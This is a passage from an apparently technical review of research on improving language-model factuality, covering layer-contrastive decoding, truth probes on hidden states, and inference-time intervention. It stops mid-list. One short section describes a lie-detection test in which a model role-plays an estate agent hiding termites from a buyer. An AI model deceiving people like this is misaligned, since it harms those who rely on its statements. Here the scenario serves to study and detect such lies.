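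On the news part of FACTOR, DoLa gained 0.5 points or less on the three newer models, which agrees with Da Silva and colleagues' results. On the Wikipedia part, which they didn't test, it gained 3.5 to 5 points. This is the best evidence in the multiple-choice results that layer contrasting still helps some later models, although it needs to be checked with normalised scores. But on Gemma 2 2B, DoLa lowered the news score from 67.7 to 46.5. If this model resembles the larger Gemma 2 9B, its early layers may give high probability to the wrong tokens, and contrasting with them could badly distort the ranking.

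### Following each token across many layers

In *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) observed that names and dates in Llama 2 7B tend to gain probability abruptly in the upper layers, and that the layer where this happens varies from token to token. Their method, cross-layer entropy-enhanced decoding (END), therefore measures how abruptly each candidate token's probability rises across layers, instead of choosing a single early layer.

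For each token, the program takes its probability at several layers and divides each value by their total. The results add up to 1 and show how the token's probability is distributed over the layers. Their entropy H(x) is low if most of the probability falls in a few layers, and high if it is steady throughout. END then adjusts the final probability:

score(x) = q(final, x) · e^(−λH(x))

The constant λ sets the strength of the adjustment. (The printed formula for the entropy lacks its minus sign, but the explanation makes the intention clear.)

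Suppose "Seattle" has probabilities of 0.60, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50 at four layers, and "Olympia" has 0.01, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40. Using natural logarithms, their entropies across the layers are 1.38 and 0.73. At λ = 1, "Seattle" scores 0.125 and "Olympia" scores 0.194, so END chooses "Olympia", the correct answer. At λ = 0.25, "Seattle" stays ahead. With *n* layers, the entropy is at most the natural logarithm of *n*, so END can change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of *n* to the power λ, while DoLa's ratio has no such limit.

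Wu and colleagues tested END on chat models, using a fine-tuned GPT-3 to mark their written answers to TruthfulQA. The last column below again assumes that the marker counted every "I have no comment" as truthful.

| Model and method | Truthful | "No comment" | Truthful share of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary | 58.4% | 20.3% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B, DoLa | 61.9% | 14.0% | 56% |
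| Llama 2 7B, END | 66.7% | 5.5% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ordinary | 70.3% | 26.1% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, END | 76.9% | 5.3% | 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B, ordinary | 73.6% | 34.2% | 60% |
| Qwen 2 7B, END | 70.8% | 8.6% | 68% |

END made all three models answer more often, and a larger share of their answers was truthful. Qwen 2's overall truthfulness fell, because it answered many questions that it had safely refused before. Multiple-choice scores rose by less than a point on every model. END also raised Llama 2 7B's share of correct answers on TriviaQA from 44.4% to 46.9%, while DoLa raised it to 45.2%.

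Activation Decoding, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses entropy but measures it across positions in the prompt. For each candidate token, it measures whether a few positions activate the token strongly at one intermediate layer or many do so weakly. Chen and colleagues had found that correct answers tend to have sharper activations, so the method favours tokens with low entropy. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, it reached 46.4% on TriviaQA, close to END's score. On FACTOR, it raised the Wikipedia score from 57.0 to 60.6 but lowered the news score from 64.7 to 51.3.

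Both methods did less well when Yu and colleagues ran them on newer Llama models. On Llama 3.1 8B, END raised the share of informative answers on TruthfulQA from 42% to 48% but lowered the share of truthful answers from 89% to 87%. On Llama 3.2 3B, it lowered the score on the mathematics test GSM8K by 4 points. Yu and colleagues wrote their own version of END, so differences in the code may have affected its results. Activation Decoding improved GSM8K scores by 1 to 3 points on three Llama models but made little difference on trivia questions. If the probabilities of correct and incorrect tokens rise at the same layer in these models, their cross-layer entropies will be similar, and END will have little basis for telling them apart.

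### Contrasting with a pruned copy

PruneCD contrasts the full model with a weaker, pruned version of itself instead of with an early layer. The pruned model skips a few middle layers but runs the last ones, so its final hidden state is in the form that the unembedding matrix was trained to decode. To choose which layers to skip, Yu and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the drop in MC1 on TruthfulQA. They then removed the layers with the largest drops together, up to eight of them in the 8B model. As in contrastive decoding, each token's score is the full model's log-probability minus λ times the pruned model's.

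The pruned version's prediction is much more informative than an early layer's. On the same trivia questions, its entropy was 3.27 bits, and 15.5 of its top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25, compared with 0.43 for the early layer. The program runs both versions in one batch, and generation was only about 6% slower than ordinary decoding.

On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, PruneCD raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 89% to 93% and the share of informative answers from 42% to 85%. Part of the gain in informative answers came from a change in format, as the model often wrote "I have no comment" followed by a short reason, and the automatic graders counted such replies as both truthful and informative.

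DoLa lowered truthful answers to 79% and raised informative ones to 66% in the same experiment, which is harder to explain because a flat contrast should leave greedy decoding unchanged. The repetition penalty of 1.2 may be responsible. The prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, so a penalty on words already in the text could discourage that reply. Running ordinary decoding with the same penalty would show how much of the change comes from contrasting layers.

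PruneCD's multiple-choice gains are smaller. On Llama 3.1 8B, MC1 rose from 38.6 to 42.8 and MC2 from 58.6 to 61.7. These scores appear to be normalised, because DoLa's MC2 fell by 2 points in the same test, and omitting the softmax would normally have raised it. On Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, MC1 rose by 1 point but MC2 fell by almost 5.

Other tasks are a better test, because Yu and colleagues used TruthfulQA to choose the layers. On TriviaQA and a similar dataset, Natural Questions, PruneCD gained about a point or less on all four models. On GSM8K it gained 2.6 to 4.6 points, including a rise from 77.2% to 81.4% on Llama 3.1 8B. With one setting for every task, it still gained 2 to 4 points on GSM8K with the three Llama models, while DoLa gained 1 point on the largest and lost slightly on the other two.

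The newest models in any of these decoding tests date from 2024. The clearest improvement on those models is in arithmetic reasoning, and it comes from a method that no longer uses an intermediate layer.

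## Training classifiers on hidden states to detect false statements

To train a probe, a researcher chooses a property, such as truth, and supplies labelled examples. The classifier learns whatever pattern in the hidden states predicts the labels. The lenses and DoLa, by contrast, use no information about which statements are true. A probe outputs a single score for the chosen property, whereas a lens outputs a list of words.

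Most truth probes follow the same procedure:

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run the language model on each statement and save the hidden state at one layer and one token, often the last. The model's weights stay fixed.
3. Fit a classifier that takes this vector and returns a probability that the statement is true.
4. Test the classifier on topics that are absent from its training data.

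Testing a probe on topics absent from its training data is important because a hidden state also carries information about a sentence's topic and wording. A probe trained and tested only on sentences about cities might learn which city names tend to occur in true sentences.

### SAPLMA: a small network tested on new topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied this procedure to 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. They built most of the sentences from tables. For example, they used the row for hydrogen to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and made a false version by replacing 1 with 34, from another row. They used ChatGPT to write the general science facts and their opposites, then removed 48 statements that at least one of two human checkers questioned.

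Azaria and Mitchell's method, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), uses a small feed-forward network. Its input is the last token's hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, which passes through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to one output between 0 and 1. They trained the network on statements from five topics, tested it on a sixth, and repeated this until each topic had been the test topic. They did this for five layers in each of two 32-layer models. Guessing would be about 50% accurate.

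| Layer | OPT-6.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65% | 83% |
| 20 | 71% | 81% |
| 24 | 69% | 76% |
| 28 | 65% | 73% |
| 32 | 64% | 71% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 71% to 83% comes from the best layer of each model, which the researchers identified from the test results. This probably inflates the figures only slightly, because there were only five layers to choose from. Accuracy varied more by topic. At layer 16 of Llama 2, it was 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training data contained more about cities.

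OPT did much worse when asked directly, judging only 54% of the statements correctly with a few labelled examples in the prompt. This is a weak baseline because OPT was not trained to follow instructions, but it shows that the hidden states contained information that simple prompting didn't bring out.

A sentence's probability is a poor substitute for a probe because it depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are. OPT gives "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", while the SAPLMA probe scores the first sentence 0.03 for truth and the second 0.62.

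Azaria and Mitchell also trained the classifier on shuffled labels to see whether it could memorise its data. Its training accuracy fell from 86% to 62.5%, and they concluded that it lacks the capacity to memorise everything. This doesn't follow, because the network has about 1.1 million parameters, and even a linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can in principle fit almost any labelling of 5,000 points. Five passes through the data were probably too few for memorisation. The tests on new topics are better evidence that the classifier learned something general, although all the training sentences were affirmative, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out.

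### Logistic regression and the difference of means

Logistic regression is a simpler probe, with one weight for each entry of the hidden state:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 parameters. If the probe works, a weighted sum is enough to separate true statements from false ones, and *w* is a candidate for a truth direction.

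Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a direction without fitting any weights. They averaged the hidden states of the true statements and subtracted the average for the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

In "The Geometry of Truth", Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the truth direction when another feature overlaps with it. Suppose that truth contributes (1, 0) to a two-entry hidden state and falsehood contributes (−1, 0). A second feature, such as formality, adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2), whether or not the statement is true. True statements then have the hidden states (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and false ones have (1, 2) and (−3, −2).

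The true states have mean (1, 0) and the false states have mean (−1, 0). The difference between the means, (2, 0), points along the truth direction, but it classifies badly because the false state (1, 2) has a larger first entry than the true state (−1, −2). Logistic regression instead finds the direction (1, −1), which separates the statements perfectly because subtracting the second entry from the first gives 1 for both true states and −1 for both false ones. However, moving a state along (1, −1) changes its formality as well as its truth.

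For classifying statements similar to the training data, Marks and Tegmark therefore add a correction:

p = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states around their class means. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the states vary for reasons other than truth. In the example, with a little noise in the data, the correction recovers a direction of roughly (1, −1). On other kinds of data, they use θ alone.

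In Llama 2 13B and 70B, the difference of means classified new kinds of statements about as well as logistic regression. To test which direction affects the models' behaviour, Marks and Tegmark asked the models to label statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as true or false. At the end of each false statement, they shifted the hidden states along a probe's direction, far enough to give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. They rated the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a model that called the false statements true as confidently as it did true statements.

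The difference of means had a clear advantage over logistic regression only on the smaller model. With directions learned from sentences about cities, it scored 0.77 on the 13B model, while logistic regression scored 0.13. On the 70B model, the scores were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. When the researchers turned true statements false on the 70B model, logistic regression scored higher, with 0.99 compared with 0.89 for the difference of means.

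A control by Marks and Tegmark makes the effects harder to interpret. They computed another direction from the difference between probable and improbable text that made no factual claims. This direction was a poor guide to truth overall, but its effect on the 13B model's answers scored 0.70. A direction can therefore change a model's true-or-false answers even if it detects truth poorly.

### Contrast-consistent search: no truth labels

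In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) replaced the truth labels with the rule that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". For "Are cats mammals?", the "Yes" text is true and the "No" text is false, but training doesn't use this information.

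The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is the final word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe with a sigmoid to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With this term alone, the probe could output 0.5 every time, so the second term gets smaller as the lower of the two probabilities approaches 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

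Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one option, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. On the question-answering model UnifiedQA, such prompts lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The evidence for this comes mainly from UnifiedQA, because the prompts had little effect on most of the other models.

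The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", because a probe with true and false swapped can satisfy both conditions equally well. Burns and colleagues used labels for this one choice, reporting whichever reading was more accurate on each test set, though they also suggest a way to choose without labels. CCS may also find a property other than truth that differs between the two versions of a statement, a problem that *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses. CCS needs both versions of every statement, which Azaria and Mitchell consider impractical for checking text that a model has just written.

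### Choosing the layer and the token

Of the five layers tested, SAPLMA worked best on layer 20 in OPT and layer 16 in Llama 2, so researchers have to choose the layer separately for each model. *LUMOS* (2026), which uses SAPLMA, tries all the layers and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on data outside the final test. It scores the four options of a multiple-choice question and picks the one with the highest score. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), a study of how probes fail on altered statements, chooses the layer using the original statements and keeps it for the altered ones.

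Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide which hidden states to read. They had the model judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced some of its hidden states with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. The model's verdict changed when they replaced states at the city name, at the end of the statement or at the end of the prompt. They chose the end of the statement, where the hidden state can summarise the whole claim. In Llama 2 13B, they read layer 15 at the full stop. At the last word, the largest differences between hidden states sometimes came from the word itself. For example, sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

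In a free-form answer, the last token may be far from the claim that matters. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, give the example "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Only changing "Hartford" would make the answer wrong, so they call its tokens the exact answer tokens. They trained linear probes at different token positions to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The table shows the probes' AUROC for Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA questions and on mathematics problems.

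| Signal | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, end of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Reading at the exact answer instead of the last token added 18 points on Mistral's mathematics but only 2 points on Llama's trivia. The method in the last row needs no trained classifier, and on the Llama model it comes 4 to 6 points below the best probe, so part of what the probe detects is already visible in the output scores.

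Orgad and colleagues found the best signals in the middle and later layers. The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the exact answer. Probing at the exact answer requires a second language model to locate it in each reply. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which probes 12 models, found the same trends at all three token positions it tried, so the choice of position may affect a probe's accuracy more than a study's general conclusions.

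### Judging the model's own answers

The SAPLMA results above are for sentences the researchers supplied. Many of the false ones, such as the claim that hydrogen's atomic number is 34, are sentences a model would be unlikely to write. A model's own errors are harder to detect because the model gave them a fairly high probability.

Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier, SAPLMA, on 245 factual sentences that OPT wrote when continuing from true statements. Three people checked the sentences against the web and found 49% to be true. SAPLMA, trained on all six topics, classified at most 64% correctly. It marked about 70% of the sentences as true, although its AUROC reached 0.76.

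The scores ranked the sentences better than accuracy at the 0.5 cut-off suggested. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut-off, it rose to about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest reached 71%. The scores were badly calibrated on this text, since a sentence that scored 0.8 would be marked false. The best-performing layer also changed from 20 to 28, and they couldn't explain why.

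"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" offers two reasons why a model might write a sentence that its hidden states mark as false. First, the model commits to each word before it has the rest of the sentence. After "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 added "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false, although a true ending was still possible. Second, a sentence may have many correct endings, each with a low probability, and one false ending that is more probable than any of them.

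A probe on a model's own answers can also succeed by recognising hard questions. Orgad and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. That score probably reflects how likely the model is to get the question right, and the probe could reach it without distinguishing a true answer from a false one to the same question.

Comparing several answers to one question removes the shortcut. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and chose the one the probe scored highest, which raised accuracy on all three tasks. The gain was small on trivia questions that the model usually answered correctly, but reached 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model did not favor the right answer. The probe could therefore often identify a correct answer that the model produced only some of the time.

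Errors that a model repeats are harder to identify. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict how a model's 30 answers to a question would vary. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by comparing answers to the same question. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and count how often a score ranks the correct answer higher:

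K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

If a question has two correct and three incorrect answers, there are six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A score that ranks the correct answer higher in five of them gives K = 0.83. Different scores can give different values of K for the same answers. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge "hidden" when a score that uses the model's internal states gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

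"Inside-Out" tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, performers' record labels and books' authors. For each question, the researchers collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples, and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. Another language model marked the answers as correct or incorrect. A linear classifier on the hidden states gave each answer an internal score. The external scores were the answer's probability, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct.

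The internal score was higher on all three models, by a relative 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the average is a poor predictor of the gap on another model. The internal score also had an advantage over the external scores, because its classifier was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations. This extra training data may explain some of the gap.

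For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 samples. Chance is unlikely to account for most of these cases. A random ranking would put the correct answer first about 9% of the time if the list had only ten wrong answers, but 1,000 samples on an obscure question probably give far more than ten.

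Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy by a relative 12% over greedy decoding. Accuracy could rise by a further 40% if the model generated the correct answer at least once for the questions where none of its samples was correct. A better classifier alone would not help with those questions.

### Detecting invented names and dates in long answers

A long answer can mix true and false claims, so a single score for the whole text is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) score every token as the model writes it. They focus on entities such as names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries in the text.

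The probe's training data consists of detailed answers that models wrote to thousands of prompts about general topics, famous people, scientific references and court cases. To label the data, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The last two both counted as hallucinations, so the probe also learns to flag some entities that are merely hard to verify.

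The probe is the same sigmoid of a weighted sum, applied at each token about 95% of the way through the network. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so a training loss that required a high score for every token would penalise the probe for scoring the correct tokens low. Obeso and colleagues start training on individual tokens, then gradually switch to a loss that requires only one token in a false span to score high, but every token in a true span to score low.

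On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. Training it together with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights, raised this to 0.90. The adapters can change what the model writes, so the training included a penalty to limit such changes. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71 and needed much more computation.

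The labels contain many errors. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels for 84% of 50 entities. Claude found 81% of the errors deliberately inserted into passages, but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Even a perfect detector would score below 1 against these labels. The result is still useful because the linear probe adds almost no computation and works while the model is writing its answer.

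Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short questions, but the reverse did not hold. A probe trained on one model could detect hallucinations in text from other models, so it may respond partly to what invented details look like, and not only to the writing model's lack of knowledge.

### Changing the output with inference-time intervention

A truth direction can also serve to change an answer. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention* (a different team from the one behind contrastive decoding), did this with attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention sublayer. Inference-time intervention (ITI) works as follows:

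1. Run the model on question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA and save each head's output at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head and rank the heads by accuracy on held-out pairs.
3. Select the best heads. For each one, compute a truth direction θ and the standard deviation *s* of the head's outputs along it.
4. While the model writes, shift each selected head's output *o* at every token:

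o′ = o + α s θ

For many attention heads in LLaMA-7B, a classifier trained on the head's output did no better than guessing, while the best head's classifier separated true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues chose to shift the outputs of 48 heads with a strength of α = 15, which moves each output by 15 standard deviations, far outside its normal range.

The main score in the results multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B trained further on instructions or conversations.

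| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 43.5% | 31.6% → 49.1% | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

The gains on TruthfulQA are large, but so are some of the side effects. Perplexity on web text rose by 38% for LLaMA-7B and doubled for Vicuna, assuming the cross-entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual. Vicuna's share of informative answers, calculated from the table, fell from 93% to 84%. Stronger shifts made LLaMA-7B reply "I have no comment" more often.

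For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues used only 5% of the questions to find the directions. Putting worked examples from the same 5% into the prompt did better than ITI, with a combined score of 49.5%. Using both raised the score to 51.4%.

The choice of direction mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the difference of means raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the linear probe's weights raised it to 34.8%, CCS to 33.4% and a random direction to 31.2%. Marks and Tegmark also found that the difference of means had the larger effect on the output of Llama 2 13B.

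Without retuning, ITI also raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the directions capture more than patterns specific to TruthfulQA.

ITI adds almost no computation because it applies the same shift to every token in every text. Li and colleagues could write this shift permanently into the model's bias terms. Once the directions are set, ITI does not check whether the model is about to say something false, so it shifts correct and wrong answers alike.

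## What truthfulness probes learn, and where they fail

A probe that separates true from false statements on a new topic detects some property that carries over between topics. That property may be truth, but it may also be how plausible a sentence is, how much it resembles the model's training text, or whether the things it names belong together. Most test sets can't distinguish these properties. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true, plausible, and similar to many sentences on the web. To find out which property a probe detects, researchers need statements that are true but lack the other property, or false but have it.

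| What the probe may detect instead of truth | Test that separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| Topic | Test on topics that are absent from training |
| Whether the named things belong together | Negate the statements |
| Plausibility | Use false statements that the model finds as probable as true ones |
| Resemblance to training text | Change the wording but not the meaning |
| Difficulty of the question | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
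| Obedience to the prompt | Use prompts that call for a false answer |

SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network, did reasonably well on new topics. Probes have had more trouble with the other tests.

### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers. They then negated statements from two of the topics, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. Negation reverses a statement's truth but keeps its topic and nearly all its words. The table shows the range of accuracy over layers 52, 56 and 60, where guessing would score about 50%.

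| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, some negations in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% is more informative than 50%, because the probe's output still depends on something in the statement but is wrong more often than right. This would happen if the probe detected the association between the earth, the sun and orbiting, but not the "doesn't".

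For the last row, the training data included the original version of every negated test statement, plus negated statements from the other topic. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely accompanies truth in the training data. However, when they tested on scientific facts, only 550 of the roughly 16,600 training statements were negated, so a probe could misclassify all of these and still fit over 96% of its data.

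### What would make a hidden state a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann also ask what it would take to measure a model's beliefs, if it has any. Asking the model isn't enough, because its training rewards reasonable replies, not accurate reports of its internal state. With people, actions offer other evidence. For example, someone who keeps buying shares presumably expects them to rise. But a language model only produces text, which anything in the prompt can influence.

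A probe avoids these problems only if its scores have the properties of degrees of belief. In formal theories of belief, anyone with a degree of belief in a claim also has one in its negation, and the two add up to 1. If a probe gives 0.9 to "The earth orbits the sun" and 0.8 to its negation, the scores cannot both be the model's degrees of belief.

Consistency under negation is not enough to show that a probe tracks truth, though. The property "most people would agree with this" also usually reverses when a statement is negated, and it nearly always matches truth on sentences about cities and chemical elements, so more negations in the training data would not separate the two. Levinstein and Herrmann worry more generally that training on labels can pick out any feature that fits them, and that this feature may stop tracking truth on other data.

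They treat whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. They reject several arguments that such models cannot have any, partly because keeping track of the truth can help a system achieve other goals. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a later paper by Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), proposes conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like.

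### A second direction explains the reversal

*Truth is Universal* offers an explanation for the failure on negations. It models the hidden state of a statement as a sum of three parts:

h ≈ μ + τ t(G) + τ p t(P)

Here μ is the average state for that set of statements. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t(G) points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t(P) points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones.

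The product τ*p* is 1 whenever the claim would be true without the word "not". "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have τ*p* = 1. The direction t(P) may therefore reflect whether Paris and France are associated.

In a toy model with t(G) = (1, 0) and t(P) = (0, 2), the four kinds of statement have these states after subtracting μ:

| Statement | Hidden state | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
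|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction t(G) + t(P) = (1, 2). It classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. When t(G) and t(P) are at right angles, as they are here, this happens whenever t(P) is longer than t(G).

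The researchers fitted both directions by least squares on Llama 3 8B, using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements about six topics. The general direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They found a similar structure in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families.

Their detector, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), measures how far a state lies along t(G) and along a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. It uses the second direction because the two kinds of statement need slightly different cut-offs. A logistic regression on these two numbers then classifies the statement as true or false. The table compares its accuracy with that of other probes trained on both kinds of statement.

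| Classifier | New topics | Lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

On new topics, ordinary logistic regression did as well as TTPD, so balanced training data may solve most of the negation problem. The role-play test is harder and smaller, with 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites. In another version, the house has no termites and the agent gives nearly the same reply, so the classifier has to use information from the scenario. The high accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the termites or to the pressure to sell.

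The researchers also found signals specific to one topic. After they removed both directions from the hidden states of sentences about cities, a new probe could still separate true from false city sentences, but it failed on other topics. A probe trained on a single topic can therefore be accurate without using any general truth signal.

### The result depends on the layer and the task

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities were almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes trained on the same affirmative sentences at middle layers worked on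 both kinds.

The two directions from *Truth is Universal* change in strength over the same layers. At layer 7, t(P) accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t(G) for about 10%. At layer 12, which the earlier study examined, each accounts for about 33%, and in later layers t(G) accounts for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing. They describe the early signal as sentence polarity, but polarity alone could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones. It seems more likely that the model first represents whether two terms such as Paris and France belong together and applies "not" afterwards.

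Layer depth can't fully explain the negation failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann read layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. They also used an older model, a non-linear classifier and far fewer negations than *Truth is Universal*, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

Probes also do worse when checking a statement takes several steps. One set of statements in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* has the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on them. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The researchers didn't check whether the models could answer such questions, so some of these failures may reflect missing ability in the model rather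 than a flaw in the probe. The harder statements are also longer, which may affect the scores too.

### Training on many datasets

If a probe learns the peculiarities of one dataset, training it on many varied datasets should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA alone, using Llama 2 7B Chat. The probe was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on average on eight other datasets. The model was 63% accurate on those eight when asked directly whether each answer was correct.

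They then trained probes on 41 datasets, including question answering and generating text from structured data. They tested the probes on eight datasets from three kinds of task absent from training: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. Probes using logistic regression reached 69% and those using the difference of means 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model and 61% for using the answer's probability. Ten examples from each training dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

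Liu and colleagues take these results as a positive sign that models contain one universal truthfulness hyperplane, a flat boundary at which a linear probe switches from "false" to "true". The evidence is mixed, because the probes' advantage over asking the model varied widely. With the difference of means, it was 18 points on Mistral 7B but only 1 point on Llama 2 13B Chat.

On some of the data, probes may also rely on features other than truth. For most tasks with a single reference answer, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the false versions, so a probe could learn to recognise that model's style. This might explain why probes that were also trained on the test datasets were 90% and 96% accurate on the two sets of summaries, but only 67% on Natural Questions. In sentence completion, the "correct" answer is the more sensible continuation, which makes truth hard to separate from plausibility.

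### More plausible falsehoods

Many false statements in the SAPLMA data are absurd, such as the claim that zebras fly. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, first reproduced the original results closely. To test whether the probe relied on implausibility, they then rebuilt five of the six topics as follows:

1. Take a true statement and replace its last fact with every alternative in the table, such as every other country.
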